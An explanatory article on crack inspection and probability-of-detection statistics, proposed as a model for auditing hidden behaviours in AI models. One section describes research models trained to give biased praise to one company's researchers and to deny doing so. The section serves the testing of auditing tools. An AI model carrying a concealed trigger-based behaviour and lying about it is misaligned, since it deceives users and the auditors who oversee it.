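# Non-destructive inspection and probability of detection as a model for inspecting AI internals

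## What is a hidden flaw in an aircraft part or a neural network?

Non-destructive inspection means examining a part for flaws without damaging it. Inspectors of aircraft, pipelines and reactors send sound, X-rays or electric currents into metal and look for the disturbance that a crack causes. The terms nondestructive testing (NDT), nondestructive evaluation (NDE) and nondestructive inspection (NDI) mean nearly the same thing. In the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), a handbook on measuring how well inspections work, NDI is the inspection alone, while NDT and NDE include the analysis of its results. In aviation, engineers measure how often a procedure finds a crack of a given size and use the results to plan maintenance.

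People who check artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots, face a seemingly similar problem. A network that behaves well in every test may still behave differently under conditions the testers did not try. Researchers have built tools to examine the numbers inside a network for signs of such behavior. They might be able to measure a detection rate for these tools, as is done for crack inspections, if the two kinds of flaw have enough in common.

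### How a crack grows unseen

A fatigue crack starts and grows under repeated loading, often at loads far below what would break the part at once. In an aircraft, the repeated loads come from gusts and maneuvers (AFGROW, *Basic Information*, a page of an online handbook for aircraft designers) and from pressurizing the cabin on every flight. The crack starts where stress is locally high, such as at the edge of a fastener hole or at a scratch left by a tool. *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety* (Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish, 2010), a US Air Force review of structural accidents, traces cracking to defects in material and manufacture, corrosion, poor maintenance and stresses that the designers did not foresee.

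Each time the load rises, the crack opens slightly and its tip moves forward. Each step is tiny, but it can leave a ridge on the broken surface, and investigators can later count the ridges like tree rings. A longer crack concentrates more stress at its tip, so the steps usually lengthen as the crack grows. When the crack reaches its critical size, the remaining metal can no longer carry the load, and the part breaks all at once.

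The crash of a Dan-Air Boeing 707 near Lusaka, Zambia, in May 1977 shows how long a crack can grow before a part fails. The right half of the horizontal tail failed on the approach, and all six people on board died. By counting ridges on the broken surface, investigators found that a crack had grown for about 7,200 flights in the upper edge of the tail's rear spar, one of its main beams. It started at a fastener hole as a corner crack of 0.02 to 0.03 inch, well under a millimeter, and reached a couple of inches before the spar broke, growing an average of about seven thousandths of a millimeter per flight. A backup member then carried the load for roughly another 100 flights, and nobody noticed the break. The maintenance check that might have revealed it was done only every 630 flights or so.

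A crack can also stay hidden until the part fails. On a KC-135, an Air Force tanker, a fatigue crack in the lower wing surface reached critical size while still covered by the countersunk head of a fastener, and a 28-inch failure of the wing panel followed. Tiffany and colleagues conclude that visual inspection could not have found the crack.

Engineers call such a flaw latent because it is already in the part but does not yet change how the part performs. A strength test therefore gives only limited assurance. In a proof test, engineers load a structure beyond anything it should meet in service. If it survives, it contains no crack large enough to have broken it at that load. Smaller cracks may remain, and AFGROW's *Description of the Proof Test Method* explains that ordinary loads can then grow them until the structure fails in service.

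Fracture mechanics shows how large a crack can be and still pass the proof test. In the simplest case, a wide plate under stress σ with a crack of half-length *a*, the plate breaks when σ√(π*a*) reaches the material's fracture toughness *K*, a fixed property. The critical size is therefore *K*²/(πσ²), which falls with the square of the stress. If the proof stress is 1.5 times the highest stress in service, the critical crack in the test is smaller than the critical crack in service by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. A part that would break in flight with a 45 mm crack would therefore break in the test with a 20 mm crack, but would pass with one of 19 mm. Passing the test gives assurance only for the minimum number of flights a crack would need to grow from 20 to 45 mm.

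A fatigue test goes further, since it applies the repeated loads of many years to a full-size airframe. It too can miss what matters. Tiffany and colleagues list three aircraft types whose tests lasted far longer than some of the aircraft in service did:

| Aircraft | Fatigue test without failure | Failure or sudden cracking in service | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-5 | 16,000 hours | 1,900 hours | Tool mark in the lower wing surface |
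| KC-135 | 43,200 or 55,000 hours (the review has both figures) | 1,800 to 17,000 hours, 28 incidents | Poorly made fastener holes |
| F-111 | 40,000 hours, ten design lifetimes | 105 hours | Large flaw from forging |

The F-111 that failed had a forging defect that the test airframe, built to the same design, did not have. Testing the sound airframe could not reveal that defect, so finding it required inspecting the individual part.

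Tests can also apply the wrong loads. An F-15C fighter broke apart in the air in November 2007, and investigators traced the failure to a structural member that a subcontractor had machined too thin. Further analysis found high stress in the same area, which the original fatigue test had not revealed. The test loads were milder than those in actual use by a factor of ten or more, and the test aircraft probably lacked the machining error. Inspectors then found fatigue cracks in nine other F-15Cs.

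### Behavior that nobody wrote line by line

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers called weights. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. To answer a question, the computer turns the text into lists of numbers and combines these with the weights, layer after layer, until it has a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, depend on the input, while the weights stay the same from one question to the next.

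Training sets the weights, which begin as random numbers. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the predicted next fragment with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, repeating this an enormous number of times. Further training, on examples of good answers or on scores for the network's own answers, turns the predictor into an assistant. Engineers write the training program and choose much of the data, but they do not write the resulting behavior. Ordinary software may contain a line of code, which a reviewer can look up, that determines how a certain kind of user is treated, but in a network whatever produces that treatment is spread over the weights.

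A hidden behavior is something a model does under some conditions but that neither ordinary use nor the model's own statements reveal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AuditBench*, a set of models for testing auditing methods. They trained models to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, and to behave normally with everyone else. Such a model would criticize a student's weak essay as usual but praise the same essay if an Anthropic researcher submitted it. A tester who never mentions an employer could read thousands of replies without seeing anything odd. Asking the model about the behavior may not help either, because the team also trained the models not to admit to it.

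Models of this sort are called model organisms, after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Researchers deliberately train them to have a known behavior in order to test detection methods on them. They correspond to the cracked test pieces that inspectors use to prove their methods for finding cracks.

The favoritism in this example is also latent, but in a different way from a crack. A crack is harmless at first, but it grows until a load that the part once carried can break it. The weights of a finished model do not change with use, so the behavior is present from the start and appears whenever a matching input arrives. The F-15C is a closer parallel, because its testing left out conditions that occurred in use. A network is easier to inspect in one respect. All copies of a model have identical weights, so an inspection of one copy holds for the rest until the developer trains the model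 again, whereas every F-111 had its own forgings with their own flaws.

Tools for finding hidden behaviors are either black-box or white-box. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. For example, an auditor may send many kinds of questions, or supply the opening words of a reply and let the model continue. White-box tools use the weights or activations. An auditor may translate activations into readable descriptions, for instance, or alter them during the computation and see how the reply changes. White-box tools are more like crack inspection and black-box tools more like a load test, but both could have a detection rate, as could any procedure that ends in "found" or "not found".

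### The statement to match

Crack inspectors can claim, with 95% confidence, that a procedure finds 90% of cracks of a given size. The 90% is a probability of detection, or POD, the chance that a stated inspection procedure finds a flaw of a stated type and size. POD normally rises with crack size, and engineers draw the relation as a curve. They estimate the curve from a limited number of test cracks, so chance could make a procedure look better than it is. To allow for this, they quote a size called a90/95, which includes enough margin that in 95 of 100 similar experiments it would exceed the true size at which POD is 90%. NASA uses the same standard for what it calls fracture-critical hardware, setting flaw sizes for which it expects most trained and certified inspectors to reach "90/95".

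Probability of detection (POD) is the share of existing cracks of a given size that an inspection finds, so it doesn't measure how many cracks exist. If 10 of 1,000 parts have a crack of that size, a procedure with a POD of 90% will find about nine and miss one. If 100 of the parts have such a crack, the same procedure will miss about ten. POD also doesn't measure false calls, which are inspection results that report a flaw where there is none. With a false-call rate of only 1%, the 990 sound parts in the first case would produce about ten alarms, compared with about nine from the cracked parts. The Department of Defense handbook therefore calls for both rates. In the handbook, the stated purpose of the exercise is to learn the largest crack that an inspection can miss, rather than the smallest it can find.

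Could anyone make such a statement about hidden behaviors in a model? Written out, it would read: this audit procedure finds 90% of hidden behaviors of this type and this size, in models of this kind, with 95% confidence. A successful audit of one model does not establish that, any more than finding one crack establishes a POD. The crack statement presupposes five things:

1. There is a declared type of flaw, such as fatigue cracks at bolt holes, and the rate applies to that type.
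2. Each flaw has a size that people can measure without ambiguity, and flaws of similar size produce similar signals.
3. The test specimens represent the real parts in shape, material and surface, and their cracks represent those that form in service.
4. The procedure is fixed, so that inspectors in the field work with the equipment, settings and instructions that the test covered.
5. The flaw does not respond to inspection: a crack is as long on the day of the inspection as it would have been had nobody looked.

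## How do ultrasound, X-rays and eddy currents reveal a crack?

Each inspection method relies on a physical effect that engineers can calculate, so cracks of similar size tend to give similar signals. Ultrasound reflects from a crack, X-rays pass through it more easily than through metal, and eddy currents have to flow around it. Each effect weakens under particular conditions, and these determine which cracks the method misses.

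### Ultrasound

The inspector presses a probe against the part, with a film of gel or oil between them because ultrasound barely crosses air. An electrical pulse makes a crystal in the probe vibrate, which sends a short burst of sound into the metal. The crystal then picks up any echoes. TWI's *Ultrasonic examination in Non-Destructive Examination*, a guide from a British welding research body, compares the method to finding submarines by echo sounding.

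The instrument plots the strength of the echoes against time. Sound travels through aluminum at about 6,300 meters per second, so the echo from the far side of a 50 mm plate arrives after about 16 millionths of a second. A crack 20 mm down produces an extra peak after about 6 millionths. The time gives the depth of the crack, and the height of the peak gives a rough idea of its size.

Sound reflects wherever it meets a material of very different density and stiffness. Air differs so much from aluminum that the boundary reflects more than 99.9% of the sound, and an air gap a thousandth of a millimeter wide is enough to cause this reflection. Tight cracks are harder to detect when their faces touch, because sound crosses at the points of contact and the echo weakens. Water or oil in a narrow crack also lets sound through.

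The smallest crack that ultrasound can find depends on the wavelength, which is the speed of sound divided by its frequency. Sound travels through aluminum at 6,300 meters per second, so at 5 MHz, or five million vibrations per second, its wavelength is about 1.3 mm. The instrument maker Evident gives half a wavelength as the accepted lower limit for detection. The U.S. Air Force's inspection manual, *T.O. 33B-1-1*, also uses this rule and puts the smallest detectable flaw in aluminum at 0.64 mm for 5 MHz and 0.3 mm for 10 MHz, under favorable conditions. The limit is gradual. A crack much smaller than the wavelength scatters a little sound in many directions instead of reflecting a beam, and its echo is lost in the background noise.

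Much of that noise comes from the boundaries between the metal's small crystals, called grains, because each boundary reflects some sound. The noise increases with grain size, according to Evident's *7.4 Castings*, which helps determine the smallest flaw an inspector can find. Raising the frequency shortens the wavelength but also increases the grain noise and reduces how deep the sound can reach. Thick forged steel is easy to inspect and has fine grains. *Ultrasonic flaw detection*, from the British Institute of Non-Destructive Testing, lists copper castings and welds in austenitic steel, a common type of stainless steel, as difficult.

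A crack's orientation also matters, because a large, smooth crack reflects sound like a mirror. If a crack 50 mm below the surface is tilted 10 degrees from the position that would return the sound straight to the probe, the echo leaves at 20 degrees and reaches the surface about 18 mm to one side, where a narrow probe will miss most of it. A crack that runs straight down from the surface is even harder to detect with a probe that sends sound straight down, because only the crack's edge faces the probe. For these cracks, inspectors put a wedge under the probe so that the sound enters at an angle. The sound can then bounce off both the crack and the surface it grows from, which form a corner that reflects the sound back to the probe.

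### Radiography

For a radiograph, the inspector places an X-ray tube on one side of the part and a film or digital detector on the other. Each millimeter of metal absorbs the same fraction of the X-rays that reach it, so the intensity falls exponentially:

I = I₀ exp(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity entering the metal, I is the intensity leaving it, and x is the thickness. The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the metal and the energy of the X-rays. Air absorbs almost nothing, so a ray that travels a distance d inside a crack comes out more intense than neighboring rays by a factor of exp(μd). The crack appears on film as a dark line.

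Suppose a 10 mm thick aluminum plate contains a crack 2 mm deep and 0.02 mm wide, and μ is 0.05 per millimeter. Rays that run along the crack's depth pass through 2 mm less metal and arrive about 10% stronger than rays that miss it. Rays that cross its width pass through only 0.02 mm less metal and arrive 0.1% stronger, which is too small a difference to see. A crack therefore has to lie nearly parallel to the beam to be visible.

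The U.S. Air Force manual's general rule is that a crack must take up at least 2% of the part's thickness to be readable on X-ray film, although some cracks show at 1% and others don't show at 5%. The change in darkness must also be abrupt. Someone reading the film can easily see a small change at a sharp line but may overlook one five times as large if it is spread over half an inch.

In *Modeling the X-Ray Process, and X-ray Flaw Size Parameter for POD Studies* (2013), Ajay Koshti of NASA worked out what happens at angles in between. Koshti treats the crack as a straight slot of depth *a* and width *W* in a plate of thickness *t*, with the beam at an angle β to the slot. As long as *W* is at least *a* tan β, some rays pass through the full depth of the slot, and air makes up a share *a*/*t* of their path. At larger angles, every ray that enters the slot hits a side wall, and the largest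 share of air in any ray's path falls to *W*/(*t* tan β). For the crack in the example, the change comes at just over half a degree.

The table gives the calculated share of air for that crack at each angle, beside the X-ray detection rate that the U.S. Air Force manual lists for that angle.

| Angle between beam and crack | Largest share of air in the beam's path (example crack) | Detection rate (U.S. Air Force manual) |
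|---|---|---|
| 0° | 20% | 96% |
| 3° | 3.8% | 89% |
| 9° | 1.3% | 75% |
| 15° | 0.7% | 48% |
| 27° | 0.4% | 23% |
| 45° | 0.2% | 4% |

At 3 degrees, the example crack has lost four fifths of its contrast, but the detection rate has dropped by only seven percentage points. The manual's table gives no crack sizes, and wider cracks would stay visible at larger angles, so its rates show a trend but can't be used to predict how detectable a particular crack will be.

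An older experiment provides a better check of the formula. In *Evaluation of the Radiographic Threshold Detection Level of Subsurface Crack-Like Defects* (1968), Tryon, at the aircraft maker Convair, placed thin foils with tapering slits on or inside quarter-inch aluminum welds, and five experienced film readers marked where each slit disappeared. With the beam aligned, they could follow a slit 0.13 mm deep, or 2% of the thickness, until it was 0.02 mm wide. Turning the beam by up to 10 degrees made no significant difference. Koshti's formula accounts for this, because some rays still pass through the full depth of such a shallow slit at angles up to about 9 degrees. At that angle, a crack of the same width but 2 mm deep would have lost most of its contrast. *Radiography of Thin Section Welds, Part 1*, a study of 13 real weld defects in 284 combinations of defect and radiograph, also found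 the expected pattern, with thicker metal, a larger angle and a narrower opening each making detection harder.

Inspectors therefore need to know in advance where a crack is likely to be and which way it will run. The U.S. Air Force manual allows an angle of at most 5 degrees between the beam and the crack, with 2.5 preferred. With the X-ray tube 72 inches from the film, the 5-degree limit covers only 6.3 inches on either side of the aiming point, so a long part needs several exposures. *Determining a number of x-ray shots for inspection of welds* (2024) reports that standards from ASTM, a US standards body, give no procedure for meeting such a limit, and that practice therefore varies across the industry.

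Fasteners and loads can also hide cracks. If a crack spreads outward from a bolt hole, the bolt or nut covers it on the film from any angle. The weight of a parked aircraft compresses the lower surface of the wing and narrows cracks there, so maintenance crews often jack the aircraft up to open the cracks before taking the X-ray.

### Eddy currents

An eddy-current probe contains a small coil that carries alternating current. The coil's changing magnetic field drives electric currents in loops in the metal below. These eddy currents produce a magnetic field that opposes the coil's field. Current cannot cross a crack, so it flows around the ends or underneath. This longer path weakens the opposing field, which changes the coil's impedance, its total opposition to alternating current.

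Impedance has two parts, resistance and a magnetic part called reactance. The instrument plots one against the other as a dot, which swings out as the probe passes over a crack. In a display from Evident's *Introduction to Eddy Current Testing*, surface cracks about 1, 0.5 and 0.2 mm deep in aluminum produce progressively smaller curves. Tilting or lifting the probe also moves the dot, but usually in a different direction, which is why the display has two axes.

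Eddy currents are strongest at the surface and weaken exponentially with depth. The depth at which they have fallen to 37% of their surface strength is called the skin depth:

δ = 1/√(πfμσ)

Here f is the frequency, σ is the electrical conductivity, and μ now stands for magnetic permeability, the metal's response to a magnetic field. A typical aircraft aluminum alloy conducts about 30% as well as pure copper, so σ is about 17 million siemens per meter. Its permeability is nearly that of empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per meter. The skin depth is then about 0.4 mm at 100 kHz and 4 mm at 1 kHz. Because of the square root, the inspector must lower the frequency a hundredfold to reach ten times as deep.

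Lowering the frequency of eddy currents makes deeper cracks easier to find but small surface cracks harder to find. At 100 kHz, the currents 2 mm below the surface have about 0.5% of their surface strength, so a crack that begins there, perhaps in the second sheet of a riveted joint, is invisible. At 1 kHz, they still have nearly 60%. A surface crack 0.1 mm deep is easier to find at 100 kHz, because about 23% of the current flows in the top 0.1 mm. At 1 kHz less than 3% does, so the crack disturbs only a small part of the current. These figures apply to thick, uniform metal, and under a small coil the currents fade at shallower depths.

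Inspectors choose the frequency to suit the crack. For surface flaws, the trade journal Quality Magazine gives a range of 100 kHz to a few megahertz, which normally lets an inspector find cracks 0.1 mm deep or less. It also describes a sliding probe that works at 1 to 50 kHz and checks rows of aircraft fasteners for cracks below the surface. The U.S. Air Force manual puts the effective inspection depth at about three skin depths, or a little over 1 mm at 100 kHz.

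Eddy-current inspection also depends on the flaw's direction. A flaw parallel to the currents hardly diverts them, so the method misses layers that have separated parallel to the surface. Edges, fastener holes and rough surfaces divert the currents too, and the resulting signals can hide a crack's signal.

### Reference blocks and signal thresholds

To interpret an echo or a swing of the dot, an inspector needs to know what signal a flaw of known size produces. The usual reference is a block of similar metal with a hole or slot of known dimensions. Before an ultrasonic inspection, the inspector places the probe on the block and adjusts the amplification until the echo from the hole reaches a set height, such as 80% of the screen. The inspector then checks that the echo appears at the correct depth and examines the part with the same settings. Eddy-current inspectors do the same with slots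 of known depth.

This procedure, called calibration, makes signals comparable between days and instruments. It does not show what share of cracks the inspection will find, because a crack may give a different signal from a slot of the same size. For example, a tilted crack can return the same echo as a much smaller drilled hole. In radiography, the reference is a thin strip of metal with holes in it, placed on the part so that it appears in the image. Koshti points out that seeing a hole whose depth is 2% of the part's thickness does not mean a crack of that depth would be visible, because the crack may be narrower than the hole and at an angle to the beam.

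The inspector also needs a threshold, the signal level above which a reading counts as a crack. It is an adjustable setting on the instrument, in units such as percent of screen height. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design* describes an automated eddy-current system with a threshold of 165 counts, the instrument's own unit. Cracks of equal depth can give different readings, and the engineers chose 165 so that 90% of cracks 0.33 mm deep would give a reading above it.

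A lower threshold catches more small cracks but also produces more false calls. Suppose readings from crack-free metal average 20 units with a standard deviation of 5, readings from small cracks average 40 with a standard deviation of 8, and both follow a bell curve. A threshold of 30 misses about 11% of the cracks and gives false calls on about 2% of the crack-free spots. Lowering it to 25 reduces the misses to about 3% but raises the false calls to about 16%. When the readings overlap heavily, no threshold works well. NTIAC's *A Technology Assessment of Probability of Detection (POD) for Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (2001), from a US defense information center, suggests using a procedure with such overlap only for a first screening, with a second method to check each alarm.

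On X-ray film, the reader's judgment serves as the threshold for detecting a crack. Tryon ranked the factors that determined the narrowest visible slit. Uneven film darkness in the weld came first and the readers' eyesight second, ahead of slit depth and beam angle.

### Predicting a miss

In all three methods a known physical law links the crack to the signal, so engineers can predict many misses as well as count them. They can calculate that a deep, tight crack at 10 degrees to an X-ray beam will barely show, or that a 100 kHz probe will not detect a crack in the second sheet. They still have to combine these calculations with evidence about the inspectors. NTIAC describes a study of cracks in the welds of nuclear plant tubing, in which Mueller and colleagues used physics to model how the X-rays would interact with each crack and separately measured how well seven inspectors read the films.

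Knowing the physical law behind an inspection does not help if the people who approve the inspection leave out one of the law's variables. NASA had certified inspectors to find cracks 60% as deep as the wall in welded pressure tanks, but its *90/95 POD Radiography Concern for COPVs and Metal Tank Welds* (2019) warned that they might find such cracks less reliably than the certificates implied. Detection depends on the beam's angle, the wall thickness, the exposure time and whether the rays have to cross two walls, and the certification tests had covered none of these. NASA acknowledged that earlier flights had carried the same risk and estimated that better tests would take about three years to introduce. Burke, Cramer and colleagues later studied the effects of angle and double walls by experiment and simulation in *Issues with Qualification of Radiographic NDE Techniques* (2026), and recommended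 that NASA reexamine its inspection standard.

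## How is a probability of detection measured?

To measure a POD, engineers give inspectors specimens with known cracks, record which cracks they find, and fit a curve of detection rate against crack size. The usual guide is the Department of Defense's 2009 handbook, MIL-HDBK-1823A. Charles Annis, the handbook's first main author, writes on Statistical Engineering's page *mh1823 Algorithms* that a draft from the 1980s had become the world standard long before the Air Force officially published it.

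### Setting up the trial

The engineers first fix the procedure, including the scanning speed and the signal threshold. If someone later changes a setting, the Department of Defense asks for another demonstration to show the effect.

The specimens should resemble the real part even in surface finish. A lathe leaves fine grooves that add noise to the signal, so a specimen with a ground surface may produce fewer false calls than the lathe-turned part it represents.

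The trial needs at least 60 cracks if the inspection records only a hit or a miss, and at least 40 if it records a signal whose strength varies with crack size. A signal requires fewer cracks because each reading carries more information. With a threshold of 3, for example, readings of 2.9 and 0.5 are both misses, but the 2.9 shows that the crack was nearly found.

Crack sizes should cover the range in which POD rises from near zero to near one, because cracks that everyone finds or everyone misses add little information. In practice, specimen sets tend to contain too many large cracks, because small ones are hard to make and often come out larger than intended.

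The trial also needs at least three times as many unflawed sites as cracked ones, so a trial with 60 cracks needs at least 180 unflawed sites. Without them, an inspector could score 100% by reporting a crack at every site. Each hole in a plate can count as a separate site, provided that knowing whether one hole is cracked does not help the inspector judge the next.

Unflawed sites also allow an estimate of the false-call rate. The handbook's minimum of 100 sites for showing a rate below 1% is lenient, because an inspector with a false-call rate of 2% would make no false calls at 100 sites about 13% of the time. To rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an inspector would need 299 sites without a false call.

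The engineers should choose several qualified inspectors at random. The Department of Defense considers testing only the best inspector unacceptable. The inspectors must not know where the cracks are, and must not have seen the specimens often enough to recognize them. They work at their normal facility, in random order as far as possible, with a monitor present. The trial also includes different probes and repeated calibrations, since these vary in service too.

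If five inspectors examine the same 60 cracks, the sample is still 60 cracks, not 300. The handbook explains this with a barrel of red and green apples. If five people look at one apple and agree that it is red, they know no more about the share of red apples in the barrel than if only one person had looked. Repeated inspections are still very important because they show how much inspectors differ.

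### A curve from hits and misses

A hit/miss trial records the size of each crack and whether the inspector found it. A simple way to get a curve from these records is to group the cracks by size and calculate the share found in each group. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* explains that narrow groups contain too few cracks for a precise rate, while wide groups obscure the effect of size. For example, if inspectors find nine of the ten cracks in a group, the estimate is 90%, but a true rate of 61% would still give nine or more hits about once in 20 trials.

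Engineers therefore assume that POD follows a smooth S-shaped curve and use all the cracks together to locate it. The usual model works with the odds of detection, which are the chance of a hit divided by the chance of a miss. It makes the logarithm of the odds a straight line in the logarithm of the crack size *a*:

ln(POD / (1 − POD)) = b₀ + b₁ ln a

For some data, *a* itself fits better than ln *a*. The number b₁ sets how steeply the curve rises, and b₀ shifts it toward larger or smaller cracks. At a POD of 50% the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the crack size at that POD, a50, is exp(−b₀/b₁). At 90% the odds are 9, so a90 is exp((ln 9 − b₀)/b₁). With b₀ = −0.56, b₁ = 6.85 and sizes in millimeters, a50 is 1.09 mm and a90 is 1.50 mm. On this curve, the odds of finding a crack nearly double when it is 10% longer.

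To choose b₀ and b₁, a computer searches for the values that make the observed results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. For each candidate curve, it multiplies together the curve's POD for every crack that the inspectors found and one minus the curve's POD for every crack that they missed. It then chooses the curve with the largest product.

Missing a large crack changes this product a lot. The example curve gives a 2 mm crack a POD of 98.5%. Finding that crack multiplies the product by 0.985, which hardly changes it, but missing it multiplies the product by 0.015. The best fit then moves to a curve that gives such a miss a higher probability, usually one with a larger a90. Annis and Gandossi (2012) describe the same effect in *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors on Hit/Miss Probability of Detection*, a report for Europe's nuclear inspection network ENIQ. They note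 that a hit on a large crack provides very little information about the inspection, because everyone expected it.

Missed large cracks also matter most for safety. Finding a very small crack may be luck. If the POD at some small size is only 5%, an inspector who examines 20 such cracks has a 64% chance of finding at least one, and could then truthfully report having found a crack that small. That report would not help anyone plan maintenance. A missed crack stays in the part and keeps growing until the next inspection, so the planner needs to know how large it might already be. No trial can give an absolute maximum, because POD approaches 100% without reaching it, so the convention is to use the crack size at which POD reaches 90%.

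The model also assumes that misses become very rare as cracks get larger, which may not be true if an inspector sometimes skips a hole or forgets to write down a result. Statistical Engineering warns that its standard software will still produce an answer for such data, but the answer will be wrong. Annis and Gandossi cite two earlier studies that allowed for human error by capping POD, at 99.5% for ultrasonic inspection of a reactor vessel and at 99.9% for radiography.

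### A curve from signals

When the instrument records a signal strength, engineers can model the signal first and calculate POD from it. They write the signal as â, pronounced "a-hat". Plotted on logarithmic scales, signal against crack size often gives a straight line with scatter around it:

ln â = β₀ + β₁ ln a + ε

The error ε follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. Some of the error comes from differences between cracks of the same size, such as their tightness or angle. It also varies between inspections of the same crack because setup and calibration are never exactly the same, as the Joint Research Centre's *Probability of Detection Curves* explains.

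The inspector reports a crack when â is above the decision threshold, â_dec. This happens when ε is greater than ln â_dec − β₀ − β₁ ln a. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its mean. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, the chance of a hit is

POD(a) = Φ((β₀ + β₁ ln a − ln â_dec) / τ)

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by β₁ gives a simpler form:

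POD(a) = Φ((ln a − μ) / σ), where μ = (ln â_dec − β₀) / β₁ and σ = τ / β₁

Here μ is the logarithm of a50, and σ measures how gradually the curve rises. More scatter makes the curve flatter, while a signal that increases faster with crack size makes it steeper.

Suppose a trial gives β₀ = 1, β₁ = 1.2 and τ = 0.3, with crack sizes in millimeters and a signal threshold of 3. A 1 mm crack typically gives a signal of e¹, or about 2.7, and roughly two thirds of such cracks give signals between 2.0 and 3.7. Most 1 mm cracks give signals below the threshold. The formulas give μ = (1.099 − 1)/1.2 = 0.082 and σ = 0.3/1.2 = 0.25, so a50 is e^0.082, or 1.09 mm. Since Φ reaches 0.90 at 1.28 standard deviations, a90 is e^(0.082 + 1.28 × 0.25), or 1.50 mm. The POD is 37% at 1 mm and 99.3% at 2 mm.

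Changing the threshold shifts the whole curve, and engineers can calculate the shift without another trial. They also need readings from flaw-free metal to calculate the effect on false calls. Suppose that half of these readings are below 1 and that their logarithms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Threshold | POD for a 1 mm crack | a90 | False calls per sound site |
|---|---|---|---|
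| 4 | 10% | 1.90 mm | 0.3% |
| 3 | 37% | 1.50 mm | 1.4% |
| 2.5 | 61% | 1.28 mm | 3.3% |
| 2 | 85% | 1.07 mm | 8.3% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 reduces a90 by nearly a third but produces about six times as many false calls. The cost of a false call depends on what it leads to. If one alarm is enough to retire an engine disk with 50 bolt holes, and false calls at different holes are independent, about half of all sound disks would be retired at a false-call rate of 1.4% per hole, and nearly all of them at 8.3%. For this reason, the Department of Defense wants false calls counted per component as well as per site when the per-component count determines the cost.

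### Passing with 29 out of 29

Sometimes engineers need to know only whether an inspector can find cracks of one particular size. NASA requires a test of this ability when a mission depends on finding cracks smaller than those in its standard table. *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual test, in which the inspector examines 29 cracks of about the same size, mixed with unflawed specimens, and must find all 29.

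The test uses 29 cracks to limit the chance that an inspector who is not good enough will pass. If an inspector's POD is exactly 90% and each crack is an independent trial, the chance of finding all 29 is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A lower POD makes that chance smaller. With 28 cracks and a 90% POD, the chance would be 5.2%, so 29 is the smallest number that keeps it below 5%.

A longer test can allow one miss. With 46 cracks, an inspector whose POD is 90% finds all of them with probability 0.9⁴⁶ and exactly 45 with probability 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵. The two add up to 4.8%, so 45 hits out of 46 also meet the standard.

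According to Parker and colleagues, an inspector who misses one crack in the 29-crack test can continue to 46. That gives a borderline inspector two ways to pass. The chance of finding 28 of the first 29 and then all of the other 17 is 29 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 2.5%. The chance of passing at once is 4.7%, so the total chance of passing is 7.2%, and the combined test gives about 93% confidence rather than 95%. Engineers could keep the 95% by choosing one of the two tests in advance.

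The 29-crack test also fails many good inspectors. An inspector with a POD of 95% has only a 23% chance of passing, and one with a POD of 99% has a 75% chance. Failing is therefore weak evidence that an inspector's POD is below 90%.

The test covers one crack size and gives no curve. People normally assume that any larger crack is easier to find, but Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* describes an exception in penetrant inspection, where a liquid seeps into surface cracks and later comes back out to mark them. If a flaw is too large, it may lose its penetrant before the inspector sees it.

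### What 95% confidence means

In the 29-crack test, 95% confidence means that an inspector with a POD of 90% or less has less than a 5% chance of passing. It does not mean that an inspector who passes has a 95% chance of having a POD above 90%. If 1,000 inspectors, each with a POD of 89%, took the test, about 34 would pass, and none of them would have a POD above 90%. How far a pass can be trusted therefore depends partly on who takes the test, which the pass rule does not account for.

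When a90 is estimated from a fitted curve, the best estimate is too small about half the time. The a90/95 value adds a margin to that estimate so that it is too small only about 5% of the time. In the signal example, 40 cracks spread evenly between 0.5 and 2.5 mm would typically give an a90/95 of about 1.63 mm, compared with an a90 of 1.50 mm. Using four times as many cracks would halve the margin.

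Annis and Gandossi checked whether the margin is large enough in hit/miss trials. They started from a known POD curve, simulated up to 10,000 trials for each of several sample sizes, and counted how often the calculated a90/95 was above the true a90. It was above in 95 to 97% of trials for every sample size tested, from 31 to 5,001 cracks.

The 95% confidence level accounts only for chance variation within the experiment. It doesn't account for specimens that are easier to inspect than real parts, or for inspectors who take more care because someone is watching. Researchers have run eddy-current trials in aircraft hangars partly for that reason. Inspectors can also miss cracks larger than a90/95. If the true a90 equaled a90/95, they would still miss one in ten cracks of that size.

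### How many cracks are enough

The handbook's minimum of 60 cracks for hit/miss trials came from experience, and Annis and Gandossi set out to test it because nobody had published a formal study. They used a curve with a true a90 of 0.264 in arbitrary units and spread the cracks evenly around its middle. These are the values of a90/95 they calculated:

| Cracks in the trial | a90/95 | Excess over the true a90 |
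|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.350 | 33% |
| 60 | 0.314 | 19% |
| 90 | 0.302 | 14% |
| 120 | 0.295 | 12% |
| 180 | 0.288 | 9% |

Even when a small trial goes well, the operator must therefore plan for larger missed cracks than the inspection actually leaves behind. Each added crack helps less as the trial grows. Annis and Gandossi write that going from 30 to 60 cracks effectively halves the confidence interval, but the reduction in their own figures is 37%.

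Their stronger argument for using 60 cracks is that smaller trials can fail to produce a usable curve. With some patterns of hits and misses, the software finds no solution or produces a curve on which larger cracks are harder to find. In simulations with 31 cracks this happened only about 0.4% of the time, but those cracks were centered exactly on the true a50. Engineers planning a real trial don't know a50, so Annis and Gandossi expect failures to be much more common in practice.

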